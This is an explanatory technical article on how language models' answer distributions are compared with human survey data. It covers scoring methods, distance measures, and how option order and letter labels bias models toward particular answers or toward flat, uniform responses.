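# Answer-order bias and uniform answers in scores that compare language models with human surveys

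## How is a language model scored against a human survey?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Researchers give such models questions from public opinion surveys and measure how closely the models' answer distributions match those of people. The answer distribution for a question is the share of respondents who chose each option or, for a model, the share of probability that falls on each option. The people a model is compared with are called the reference population, which can be a whole country or a group within it, such as Americans over 65. The resulting alignment score is usually between 0 and 1, and a model scores 1 if its answer distribution exactly matches the reference population's on every question.

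Some users of these scores want to know whose views a model reflects, for instance whether its answers are closer to those of liberals or conservatives. Others want to know whether a model can stand in for human respondents, because surveys and experiments on people are slow and expensive, as Hu, Baumann and colleagues point out in *SimBench* (2025).

Details of the scoring procedure introduce two artifacts that interfere with both aims. A model's answer can depend on the order and labels of the options, and an answer that spreads probability evenly over the options scores well against most populations.

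### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues introduced the procedure in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). Their dataset, OpinionQA, holds 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, conducted with its American Trends Panel between 2017 and 2021. The polls cover topics including guns, privacy, race and trust in science, and each had about 2,500 to 10,000 respondents. Pew also records traits such as age, income, religion and party, so Santurkar and colleagues could compute an answer distribution for each of 60 demographic groups as well as for all respondents. They compared these distributions with the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They offered the dataset as "a probe rather than a benchmark", reasoning that a model that matched the public perfectly would also match its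 prejudices.

A few months later, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic extended the idea to whole countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). They assembled GlobalOpinionQA, which contains 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, with the answers averaged within each country. They put the questions to a single Anthropic model in three ways: as written, with a preface asking how someone from a named country would respond, and translated into Russian, Chinese and Turkish.

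In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner examined the method critically and already called it the de facto standard. They applied it to 43 models, using 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's yearly American Community Survey.

### From a question to two answer distributions

One OpinionQA question asks how much confidence the respondent has in the military to act in the public's interest. It has four substantive options, "A great deal of confidence", "A fair amount of confidence", "Not too much confidence" and "No confidence at all", followed by "Refused". The researcher writes the question into a prompt, lists the options under it in the survey's order, labeled A to E, and ends with a cue for the answer. Durmus and colleagues end their prompt with "my answer would be (", so that the obvious next token is a letter.

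The researcher reads the probability that the model assigns to each option letter as the next token, so the model doesn't have to write anything. In an invented example, A gets 0.48, B 0.16, C and D 0.08 each, and E, the refusal option, 0.02. The remaining 0.18 goes to other tokens. Santurkar and colleagues exclude the refusal, because it doesn't belong on a scale of confidence, and divide the other four numbers by their sum, 0.80. This gives 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. This version of the method treats these first-token probabilities as the model's answer distribution. The refusal rate is a separate figure, here 0.02 divided by 0.82 (the total for all five letters), or about 2.4%.

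Rescaling hides how much probability the model gave to tokens other than the option letters. Santurkar and colleagues found that the letters generally held at least 30% of the probability on average, which they judged enough to rule out mere noise. Companies also often return only the most probable tokens. OpenAI's interface returned the top 100 at the time of their study, and later the top 5 or 20. If a letter is missing from the list, Santurkar and colleagues assign it the leftover probability or the smallest probability on the list, whichever is less, which is the highest its true value could be.

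Pew supplies a weight for each survey respondent to correct for people who are hard to recruit or who don't answer. For example, the weighted shares for the military question might be 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10.

The prompts so far have mentioned no population, which suits a test of whose views a model reflects by default. To test whether a model can imitate a particular group, researchers put a description of the group before the question. Santurkar and colleagues tried three forms of description: an answer to an earlier survey question (about party membership, for example), a short biographical statement, and an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues instead describe one respondent at a time and average the simulated answers in *Survey Response Generation* (2025).

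### Other ways to get a distribution out of a model

First-token probabilities are the oldest choice but no longer the only common one, and the choice matters a good deal for the score.

Repeated sampling comes closest to an actual poll. The researcher asks the model the same question many times and counts how often it picks each option. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, ask each question ten times in each format at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how random the picks are. At 1 the model draws from its own probabilities, and below 1 the likelier options become even more likely. At 0.7 the 0.60 on option A in the example would become about 0.73. Ten draws are also few, so a share estimated from them moves in steps of 0.1. Merzlyakova and colleagues note that the draws show random variation in one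 model's output, whereas a poll shows differences between people.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared two further methods with first-token probabilities. The first prompts the model to write 30 answer letters in a row, as if 30 members of the group had answered. The second prompts it for a verbalised distribution, in which it writes a percentage for each option, such as 25% for A and 20% for B. In a toy experiment, Meister and colleagues told models to simulate a biased coin and stated the bias in the prompt. The probabilities on the tokens for heads and tails were far from the stated bias, while the 30-letter sequences and the verbalised percentages were much closer to it.

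The same pattern held on surveys. Across OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and a new set of questions about books, GPT-4's average error (total variation distance, defined below) was 0.550 with first-token probabilities, 0.278 with letter sequences and 0.229 with verbalised distributions. Part of the letter sequences' error comes from their length, since each has only 30 letters and even 30 random draws from the true human distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average.

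First-token probabilities do so badly here for reasons related to training. A base model, trained only to predict text, tends to give some probability to several continuations. An instruction-tuned model, trained further to follow instructions or to satisfy human raters, often puts nearly all the probability on one. Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically assigned a probability above 0.99 to a single option. In GlobalOpinionQA, when asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the Anthropic model assigned a probability of 1.35% to "A strong economy", which 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose.

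The usual method therefore depends on the type of model. Hu and colleagues, who tested 45 models on 20 datasets, used first-token probabilities for base models and verbalised distributions for instruction-tuned models, after finding that verbalised distributions did consistently better for instruction-tuned models. This makes the comparison fairer but changes what the score measures. A model that writes "45% would choose B" is estimating other people's answers and may itself choose A every time. Its estimate is much better evidence of how well it can predict a population's answers than of whose views it reflects.

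Researchers have not yet agreed on a standard method. Ahnert and colleagues compared eight methods on ten instruction-tuned or reasoning models and four political surveys, using 32 million simulated responses. Some methods force the model to output one valid option, while others let it write freely and then have it sort its own text into an option. Verbalised distributions best matched the distributions of human subgroups. *QSTN* (2025), a software package for running questionnaires on language models, supports token probabilities, restricted answers and open answers, and leaves the choice to the user.

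### Measuring the gap between two distributions

Here, p is the model's answer distribution, q is the human answer distribution, and K is the number of options. In the example, K is 4, p is (0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10) and q is (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10).

It helps to have a measure of how spread out a single distribution is. Normalised entropy is

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log K.

It is 0 when all probability is on one option and 1 when the answer is uniform, meaning every option has the same share. In the example, it is 0.79 for the model and 0.92 for the people, so the model's answer is more concentrated.

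The simplest distance between two distributions is the total variation distance,

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

the amount of probability one would have to move to make them equal. Here it is half of 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0, or 0.2.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence comes from information theory:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ).

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is based on how much more or less likely each option is under p than under q. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use it to compare models with the census. It is not symmetric. In the example, it is 0.134 from model to people and 0.142 from people to model. It has no upper limit and is infinite if an option has zero probability under q but not under p. When q is uniform, it reduces to log₂ K × (1 − H(p)), so it depends only on how spread out p is.

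The Jensen-Shannon divergence removes both inconveniences by measuring each distribution against their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence lies between 0 and 1 when calculated with base-2 logarithms. Its square root is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which Durmus and colleagues used. In the example, the divergence is 0.034 and the distance is 0.18. Papers do not always make clear which they report, and the two values differ greatly when the distributions are similar.

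All the measures so far treat the options as unrelated categories. Santurkar and colleagues object that survey options usually have an order. Suppose everybody in a population answers "A great deal". A model that puts everything on "A fair amount" is then no closer, by total variation, than one that puts everything on "Not at all". They use the 1-Wasserstein distance instead, which multiplies the probability moved by the number of steps it travels along the scale and takes the cheapest way of moving it. On K ordered options, one step apart, this has a simple form. Let Pₖ and Qₖ be the cumulative shares, that is, the shares on the first k options together. Then

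W(p, q) = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + … + |Pₖ₋₁ − Qₖ₋₁|, where the last term has k = K.

The formula works because the total share to the left of each gap between neighbouring options has to change from Pₖ to Qₖ, so a share equal to the difference must move across the gap, which counts as one step. The model's cumulative shares are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and the people's are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, so the distance is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.3.

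Some sets of answer options have no natural order. When the last option is something like "Neither", Santurkar and colleagues place it at the midpoint of the others. Merzlyakova and colleagues judge that only about 40% of OpinionQA's answer sets form a proper scale, and they report the Jensen-Shannon distance alongside the Wasserstein distance. Ahnert and colleagues use total variation for categories such as political parties and the Wasserstein distance for ordered scales.

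### From distances to a score

To turn a distance into a score, one divides it by the largest value it can take and subtracts the result from 1. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, states the rule in this general form and applies it to reward models, which grade a language model's outputs during training. The largest possible Wasserstein distance is K − 1, reached when one side puts everything on the first option and the other everything on the last. The alignment score for a question is therefore

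1 − W(p, q) / (K − 1),

and the score for a dataset is the plain average over its questions. For the military question the three bounded distances give three different scores.

| Distance | Value in the example | Largest possible value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.20 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.18 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 1-Wasserstein | 0.30 | 3 | 0.90 |

The same pair of answers can thus score 0.90 under one measure and 0.80 under another, so scores from papers that use different distances cannot be compared directly. Meister and colleagues report the average total variation without converting it, so lower is better.

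Even within one measure, a score is hard to interpret without a comparison. Santurkar and colleagues therefore scored human groups as well as models against the US public as a whole. Each of their 60 demographic groups scored higher than any of the nine models, and most models agreed with the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change.

Researchers infer whose views a model reflects by comparing its scores against different groups, but the differences are often small. Text-davinci-003 scored 0.721 against liberals and 0.661 against very conservative respondents. On a four-option question, that gap of 0.06 is equivalent to shifting 18% of the probability by one option. Davinci, an OpenAI base model, scored 0.774 and 0.772 against the same two groups.

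## How much do the order and labels of options decide a model's answer?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues show that a survey's standard option order can decide which population a language model seems to represent. Their example is the American Community Survey's question about each person's sex, which lists "male" before "female". The answers of GPT-2, a model from 2019, can look like those of a mostly male population with the options in this order and a mostly female one when they are swapped.

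GPT-2 favours whichever option comes first and carries the letter A. This could come from position bias (choosing an option because of its place in the list), label bias (choosing it because of its letter or number), or both. An ordinary prompt can't separate them because its first option is always labelled A.

### A-bias

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues began to suspect such a bias when they looked at how spread out the models' answers were, measured by normalised entropy. In the census data, people split almost evenly between male and female, while most answer "No" when asked whether they gave birth in the past 12 months. A model that reproduced these facts would divide its probability almost evenly between the options for the first question and put most of it on "No" for the second. However, the base models' answers to both questions had similar entropy, which rose with model size whatever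 the question.

They then put each question to the models with its options in every possible order, always lettering the list A, B, C and so on from the top. Questions with more than six options have too many orders, so there they used at most 5,000, and for OpenAI's models, which cost money to query, at most 50. Over all orders, each option carries each letter equally often. A model that responds only to the content of the options must therefore pick each letter with an average probability of 1/K, where K is the number of options. A-bias is the departure from that value for the first letter:

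A-bias = P("A") − 1/K,

where P("A") is the model's average probability on "A" over the orders. On a four-option question, A-bias ranges from −0.25, for a model that never picks A, to 0.75, for one that always does.

All 43 models had a substantial bias towards the option labelled A on the 25 census questions. These models are now old, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3, and have 110 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, which tended to give the same letter every time. This explains the odd pattern in the entropies. A model that nearly always picks A has an entropy near 0 on every question. As the bias weakens with size, answers spread more evenly across the options, which raises the entropy.

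Instruction tuning made little difference to the strength of the bias. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the small models couldn't handle lettered multiple-choice questions, an ability that appears only in larger models. The wording of the prompt doesn't seem to be the cause, because eight other wordings, including an interview format and an instruction to answer as a US household, gave very similar results on the models with public weights.

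### Telling place from letter

In the A-bias test, the letter A is always at the top, so the test measures both biases together. To separate them, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran a further experiment in which they shuffled the letters as well as the options. The sex question then has four possible layouts. The table below shows the probability that three invented models would give to "male" in each layout, if every model gave a probability of 0.7 to the answer it favours.

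| Options as listed | Model that favours the letter A | Model that favours first place | Model that favours "male" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Male, B. Female | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| A. Female, B. Male | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| B. Male, A. Female | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B. Female, A. Male | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The A-bias test uses only the first two layouts, where the letter model and the place model behave identically. The other two layouts distinguish them. Across all four, the letter model gives an average of 0.7 to the letter A and 0.5 to first place. These averages are reversed for the place model. The model with a real leaning towards "male" averages 0.5 for both, so it appears unbiased on both measures.

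Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues collected 3,000 responses for each question and model, with each option's place and letter assigned at random. The models came from five families, all from 2023 or earlier: GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Pythia, MPT and LLaMA. They tested for each bias with a chi-square test, which checks whether counts depart from an even split by more than chance would produce. With 3,000 responses, the test almost always detects even a small bias, such as a 55 to 45 split between two options. A significant result can therefore mean a mild bias, and the number of questions with significant results shows how common a bias is more than how strong it is.

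Position bias and label bias both appeared on most questions, but label bias was more common. Models usually favored the letter A more strongly than the first option, particularly the smaller models. Label bias also declined less than position bias as model size increased, and it remained common at every size.

Models may favor "A" because it is also an English word that often starts a sentence. Some of the probability that a researcher counts toward option A would then come from ordinary sentences that begin with "A". Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the label "B" with "I", which starts sentences even more often. The small models switched their preference from "A" to "I", as the explanation predicts.

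This suggests labeling the options with letters that are about equally frequent, such as R, S, N, L, O and T. With these labels, the share of questions with significant label bias fell somewhat, but position bias rose substantially in both large and small models. Without a letter that stood out, the models relied more on the options' order.

Research on multiple-choice tests with right answers also suggests that labels influence models' choices. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews this work and cites a 2024 experiment that moved the option letters to different positions and found that the letter affected answers more than the position did. The review also reports that the preferred letter or position varies between models, even within one family. Always using the same order therefore adds a different fixed error to each model's score, which can distort comparisons between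 models.

### Do models share the biases of human respondents?

People's answers also depend on order. In written surveys, they tend to choose options near the top of the list, a tendency called the primacy effect. If models had the same tendency, a researcher simulating a survey might want to keep it.

In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models share human response biases, using 2,578 pairs of questions adapted from OpinionQA. In some pairs, the second version contained a change known to affect people's answers, such as reversed options, an added "don't know" or a wording that invites agreement. In others, it contained only typing errors or rearranged letters inside words, which don't change people's answers. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each version from each of nine models at a temperature of 1. They left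 out GPT-4 because it gave an average of about 21 valid answers out of 50, and none on nearly a quarter of the questions.

No model followed the human pattern on all five kinds of change that affect people. The table shows the average effect of reversing the options, over 271 pairs, for eight of the nine models. A positive number means a shift in the human direction. The last column shows the effect of rearranged letters on the same questions, and this effect should be near zero. The numbers are apparently percentage points, and an asterisk marks those that differ significantly from zero.

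| Model | Training | Options reversed | Letters rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | base | 24.9* | −0.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | base | 45.8* | 11.6* |
| Llama 2 70B | base | 5.1* | 3.2 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | tuned | −9.8* | 12.7* |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | tuned | −9.3* | 10.8* |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | tuned | −0.5 | 15.0* |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | tuned | −2.7 | 16.0* |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | tuned | −11.1* | 11.9* |

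The three base models' answers shifted in the same direction as people's, but this is weak evidence of a human-like bias. The first option was labelled A in both versions, so a preference for the letter would look the same as a primacy effect. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models still favour "A" when it isn't first in the list, which a primacy effect doesn't explain.

Five of the six tuned models shifted in the opposite direction from humans or showed no significant shift, and misspelled words changed their average answers more than reversed options did. The sixth, Solar, a tuned version of Llama 2 70B that is not in the table, shifted in the same direction as humans. These averages are signed, so large shifts in opposite directions on different questions can cancel out. The −0.5 for Llama 2 70B Chat therefore doesn't show that order had no effect on its individual answers.

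Models and people also differ in when order matters. People who are confident of an opinion are less affected by changes to a question. Tjuatja and colleagues measured a model's uncertainty by normalised entropy and found no consistent relation between uncertainty and the size of the shift. When the options were reversed, the correlation was −0.50 in the 7B base model and −0.66 in the 13B one, so their more concentrated answers shifted more, which is the reverse of the human pattern. A strong preference for "A" would produce this result, because it makes an answer both concentrated and dependent on order.

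A model's alignment score is a poor predictor of how changes in the questions will affect its answers. The two versions of GPT-3.5 had almost the same score when compared with the US public, but the changes affected their answers very differently.

### Tests on later models

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, extended this kind of test to newer models and another survey. They changed 62 questions from the World Values Survey in ten ways, and also tested one combination of two changes. Each of nine instruction-tuned models answered every version 25 times, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews. The models ranged from Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters to Llama 3.3 with 70 billion and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

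Rupprecht and colleagues expected a primacy effect, but all nine models chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first. The strength of the effect varied widely. In Llama 3.1 8B, moving an option from the top to the bottom made the model choose it more than 20 times as often. Rupprecht and colleagues compare this to oral surveys, in which people tend to favour the last options they hear. The comparison is loose, since a model doesn't hear the options one by one and has the whole list available when it answers.

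It is also unclear how much of this effect comes from position alone, because Rupprecht and colleagues describe the reversal in two ways. In one description, the numbers stay in place, so "Very important" changes from 1 to 5. In the other, each number moves with its option, so "Very important" is still 1 at the bottom of the list, and only this version would isolate position bias.

They also counted how often a model gave exactly the same distribution of answers before and after a change. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro often did so on more than half of the questions, while the 1-billion-parameter Llama did so on fewer than 5% on average. Reversing the scale made answers less stable than removing the "don't know" option did. For every model but one, answers were least stable when a reversed scale was combined with a paraphrased question. Models were also less stable on 10-point scales than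 on 4-point ones.

This measure probably exaggerates the advantage of large models, because the small models gave more varied answers even when the prompt stayed the same. Two sets of 25 answers from such a model will rarely match exactly, with or without a change to the prompt, whereas a model that gives the same answer 25 times in a row passes easily.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put format effects in more useful terms by comparing them with real differences between countries. They selected 180 four-point questions from GlobalOpinionQA with answers from 15 countries and converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 1, on which the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, or about a third of a step between neighbouring options. They then tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, all large models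 from 2024 or early 2025. They varied whether the scale ran up or down and whether the model had to reply with a number or the option's text.

A choice that most researchers would consider trivial significantly changed the answers of all five models, often by more than the typical difference between countries (0.114). If a shift of that size runs entirely towards or away from the human answers, it changes a Wasserstein-based alignment score by 0.114. This is nearly twice the gap of 0.06 between text-davinci-003's scores with liberals and with very conservative respondents.

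Two details of the design limit what we can conclude from this result. The numbers stayed in place when the scale changed direction, so the test again can't separate position bias from label bias. Khan and colleagues also set the temperature to 0, at which a model gives only its most probable answer. A slight change in the probabilities can then move an answer by a full step or not move it at all, so the effect on first-token probabilities might be larger or smaller than the effect on the answers.

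These studies all found that order and labels matter, but they differ on which options benefit. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a preference for "A" in both base and tuned models, while Rupprecht and colleagues found a preference for the end of the list in every tuned model they tested. Merzlyakova and colleagues found that on OpinionQA's four-option questions, the tuned model Gemma 12B came closest to the human answers when the option that normally comes first was moved to the end, which fits a preference for first place. *GYROval* describes the size of the bias as well established but its direction as disputed. Researchers therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that every model favours the top of the list.

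### Small effects on totals, larger effects on single answers

In some recent results, the order of the options appears to have little effect. Merzlyakova and colleagues found that Gemma 12B's Wasserstein distance from the human answers ranged from 0.267 to 0.285, depending on the order. *Stance Drift* (2026), a study of how AI systems distort the messages that people write with their help, reports an overall score of 0.570 with the usual answer scale and 0.584 with the scale reversed.

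A model's overall results can stay stable even when many of its individual answers change with the order of the options, though. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) shows this with a test of social bias instead of a survey. Each question had three options, one of which was "unknown", and appeared in three layouts so that each option took each position once. The model chose "unknown" 92.6% of the time when it came first and about 95.3% of the time when it came second or third. Using one fixed layout would have misstated the overall rate by only 0.21 percentage points. Yet on 7.8% of the questions, the model switched between answering and choosing "unknown" purely because the options had moved.

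Merzlyakova and colleagues found a more extreme order effect on only 13 three-option questions from OpinionQA. In some orders, Gemma 12B and Mistral 7B showed no variation, which suggests that the order fixed the answer almost regardless of the question. The total distance for Gemma 12B on the 134 four-option questions does not show this effect.

The instability may matter little for an average over a thousand questions if the errors cancel. But a measure of what a model answers on one topic, such as gun laws or immigration, relies on only a few questions, so the order of the options could decide the result.

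### Does the bias shrink as models improve?

The order and labels of options generally affect larger models less. A-bias was weaker in the larger of the 43 older models, and Llama 3.3 70B was steadier than its smaller relatives, even allowing for the flaw in that measure. But among the Llama 2 base models, reversing the options had a larger effect at 13 billion parameters than at 7 billion, and Tjuatja and colleagues found no consistent relation between size and response bias. The five large models that Khan and colleagues tested were also affected.

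A newer model, Gemma 4 31B, showed very little order sensitivity in a November 2026 test. *Maya a1* (2026) reports that the model changed its answer on about 3 of 246 items when the options were rotated through every position in three classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text. Laya, a different type of system that selects an option without generating text, changed its answer on 31.7% of items in one of these tasks.

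The tasks had right answers, however, and Gemma 4 got at least 96% of them right on average. Earlier research cited in the Korean paper attributes order effects to a model's uncertainty between its top choices. A model that can tell a happy review from an angry one has little such uncertainty. A question about how much confidence to place in the military has no correct answer, so order may still influence the response considerably. Gemma 4's near-perfect stability on sorting tasks is good evidence that newer models can follow a lettered list, which many of the small models of 2023 could not, but it is much weaker evidence that their answers to opinion questions no longer depend on the order.

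## What remains of the answers once option order is randomised?

A-bias is calculated by averaging a model's answers by letter. Averaging the same answers by option cancels the effect of the letters, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call the result the adjusted response. They took the idea from survey research, where pollsters randomise the order of options to correct for order effects in people's answers. They used the same orders as for A-bias, which were all possible orders except for long questions and for OpenAI's models.

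Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues illustrate the calculation with the census question on whether a person has given birth in the past 12 months. With "Yes" as option A, the model assigns a probability of 0.82 to A and 0.11 to B. With "No" as option A, it assigns 0.80 to A and 0.15 to B. After the two probabilities in each order are rescaled to sum to 1, "Yes" has a probability of 0.88 in the first order and 0.16 in the second. The adjusted response is the average, 0.52.

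### The census questions after adjustment

After adjustment, the responses of base models of every size had a normalised entropy of about 1 on every question. Entropy therefore no longer increased with model size, the trend that had led to the discovery of A-bias. Human answers are much less even, with a normalised entropy, averaged over the 25 questions, of between about 0.5 and 0.6 in most US states.

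The instruction-tuned models' entropy varied much more from question to question, but it was still generally higher than in the census. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from each model's adjusted responses to the US population, to each of the 50 states and to a uniform answer. Every model was closer to the uniform answer than to any of the human populations. Instruction tuning clearly reduced the divergence from the census only in models with roughly 70 billion parameters or more. GPT-4 came closest to the human answers, but it was closer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions.

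GPT-4's answers can be closer to uniform than to the census and still match the census better than a uniform answer would. Suppose 90% of people answer "No" and a model gives "No" a probability of 0.65. The model's divergence is 0.07 from uniform and 0.33 from the people, so it counts as closer to uniform. But the uniform answer's divergence from the people is 0.74, so the model matches them better. The measure also favours closeness to uniform, because divergence from a uniform answer can't exceed log₂ K, while divergence from a lopsided human answer has no upper limit. The 6 out of 25 is therefore a better measure of how flat GPT-4's answers were than of how much it knew.

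### Opinion polls and whole questionnaires

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the analysis on the Pew questions in OpinionQA and the international questions in GlobalOpinionQA, with the distance measures from the original studies. They left out OpenAI's models because of the cost. Again, every model scored as more similar to a uniform answer than to any demographic group or country. These measures have an upper limit, so the result doesn't depend on the peculiarities of the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

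These comparisons all take one question at a time. Another test looked at whether a model's answers together described a believable person. The model answered the 25 census questions in sequence, and each prompt listed the answers it had already given, such as "Sex is female". The researchers drew each answer at random according to the model's probabilities. They generated 100,000 completed questionnaires per model, or 500 for GPT-4, mixed them with an equal number of real census records, and trained a classifier to tell the two apart.

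On the census data, the classifier was right more than 90% of the time for every model, with or without randomised option order. On the 2016 American National Election Studies, a political survey, its accuracy was at least 99%. With equal numbers of generated and real records, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two, so 90% accuracy implies a distance of at least 0.8. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude from the census result that the distance is above 0.9, which is slightly too strong.

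Even that distance applies to whole records, and small errors add up over 25 questions. Suppose 70% of people answer "Yes" to each of 25 unrelated questions and a model answers "Yes" half the time. A classifier that sees one answer can be right at most 60% of the time, while one that sees all 25 can reach about 85%. Real answers are also related, so a classifier can detect impossible combinations such as a four-year-old veteran. The test is good evidence that the generated people are unrealistic, but it doesn't measure the error on a typical question.

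Earlier results from Argyle and colleagues were more favourable. GPT-3 predicted a respondent's answer to one election-survey question fairly well when the prompt contained that person's real answers to all the others. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that this is a different task from generating a full set of answers. A model can predict one missing answer without being able to generate a realistic full set, and a researcher who wants to replace a survey has no real answers to put in the prompt.

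### What a flat average can hide

A model that always picks "A" has an adjusted response that is exactly uniform. On a two-option question, each option gets a probability of 1 in one order and 0 in the other, which averages to 0.5. A model that gives both options 0.5 in each order has the same adjusted response. The two models differ in how much an option's probability changes between orders, which is 1 for the first model and 0 for the second. In the question about giving birth, the change is 0.72, so that model's even-looking average comes mostly from following the letters.

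The small base models nearly always picked "A", while the larger ones often gave answers close to uniform even when the options were in the census's original order.

Similar problems arise outside surveys. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines tests in which a model chooses the better of two texts. A model that always picks the first text scores 0.5, as if it had no preference, so the paper separately counts the pairs where the choice changes with the order. Across 27 runs, the choice depended on position in 8% to 84% of pairs, with a median of 40%.

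### Averaging also weakens real preferences

A model with both a preference and a label bias is more realistic than one that only follows letters or one that ignores them. The following numbers are invented for illustration and based on the assumption that preference and bias add in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is 0 at a probability of 0.5 and grows without limit as p approaches 1.

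Suppose a model would give one of two options a probability of 0.60, or log-odds of 0.41, if the labels had no influence. Suppose also that the label "A" adds 2 to the log-odds of whichever option carries it. When the preferred option is labelled A, its log-odds are 2.41 and its probability is 0.917. When it is labelled B, its log-odds are 0.41 − 2 = −1.59 and its probability is 0.169. The two probabilities average to 0.543, which is less than half as far from an even split as the original 0.60.

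| True lean | Probability as option A | Probability as option B | Average of the probabilities | Average of the log-odds, converted back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.917 | 0.169 | 0.543 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.967 | 0.351 | 0.659 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.993 | 0.720 | 0.856 | 0.95 |

Averaging probabilities across the two option orders pulls every lean towards 0.5 because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1. The bias can raise an already high probability only slightly in one order, but can lower it much more in the other. Log-odds have no such limits, so the biases of +2 and −2 cancel and the average is the true lean.

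How far this could explain the flat census results depends on the size of the bias. With a bias of 2, a model that leaned 0.95 towards "No" on the question about giving birth would still average 0.86, with a normalised entropy of 0.59. An entropy near 1 would therefore rule out such a strong lean. With a bias of 6, the same lean would average 0.52, with an entropy above 0.99. A model with that much bias picks "A" almost every time, as the smallest models did, so their adjusted responses are almost no evidence of what they had learned. The flat answers of the larger base models are better evidence that they had no strong lean, because their A-bias was weaker.

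In the example where "Yes" had a probability of 0.88 in one order and 0.16 in the other, averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 0.54, close to the adjusted response of 0.52. The model leans only slightly towards "Yes", the answer that few people give.

PriDe, a method for correcting label bias, relies on the same assumption as the illustration. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) describes PriDe as treating the observed probabilities as a term for the label combined with a term for the content. If the two terms multiply, their logarithms add. With two options and two orders, this assumption always fits the data, because two unknowns (the lean and the bias) can reproduce any two observed probabilities. Questions with three or more options have enough orders to test it. Averages of log-odds also depend heavily on very small probabilities,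 which a researcher often has to guess when a company returns only the most likely tokens.

A model can look confident or almost indifferent between options depending on which correction for option-order bias is used. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) reports the average probability of the top option on MMLU, a knowledge test with four options per question. For Llama 2 7B Chat, it was 0.751 before correction, 0.743 after PriDe and 0.345 after averaging over rotations of the options. A uniform answer would give 0.25.

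This difference matters less for a test with right answers, because only the top option counts. Khan, Logesh L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, compared averages of probabilities with averages of log-probabilities in two small models and found almost the same accuracy. In one example, which asked what items would be most useful at home in a power failure, a compressed version of Qwen3-0.6B picked "A" in all four orders. The picks alone would have shown no preference, but flashlights and batteries still had the highest average, at 0.38 against 0.24 for the next option. A survey score uses the whole distribution, so the difference between 0.38 and 0.80 for flashlights would matter there.

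### Is order-following a sign of indifference?

*Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of whether models have consistent preferences, interprets order effects more favourably. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both when the sum was $1,000. The study takes "always pick A" to be the model's way of expressing indifference when it has to choose. As further evidence, it shows that treating such pairs as 50–50 makes a model of GPT-4o's preferences predict the remaining choices much better.

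The car example shows that a model can follow the letters on one question and have a real preference on a neighbouring one. But a fixed label bias would produce the same pattern without expressing anything. With a bias of 2 in log-odds, "A" is the more likely answer in both orders for every true lean between 0.12 and 0.88, including some fairly strong preferences. Even then, counting all these pairs as 50–50 would improve predictions, because it is a better guess than a preference for whichever option came first.

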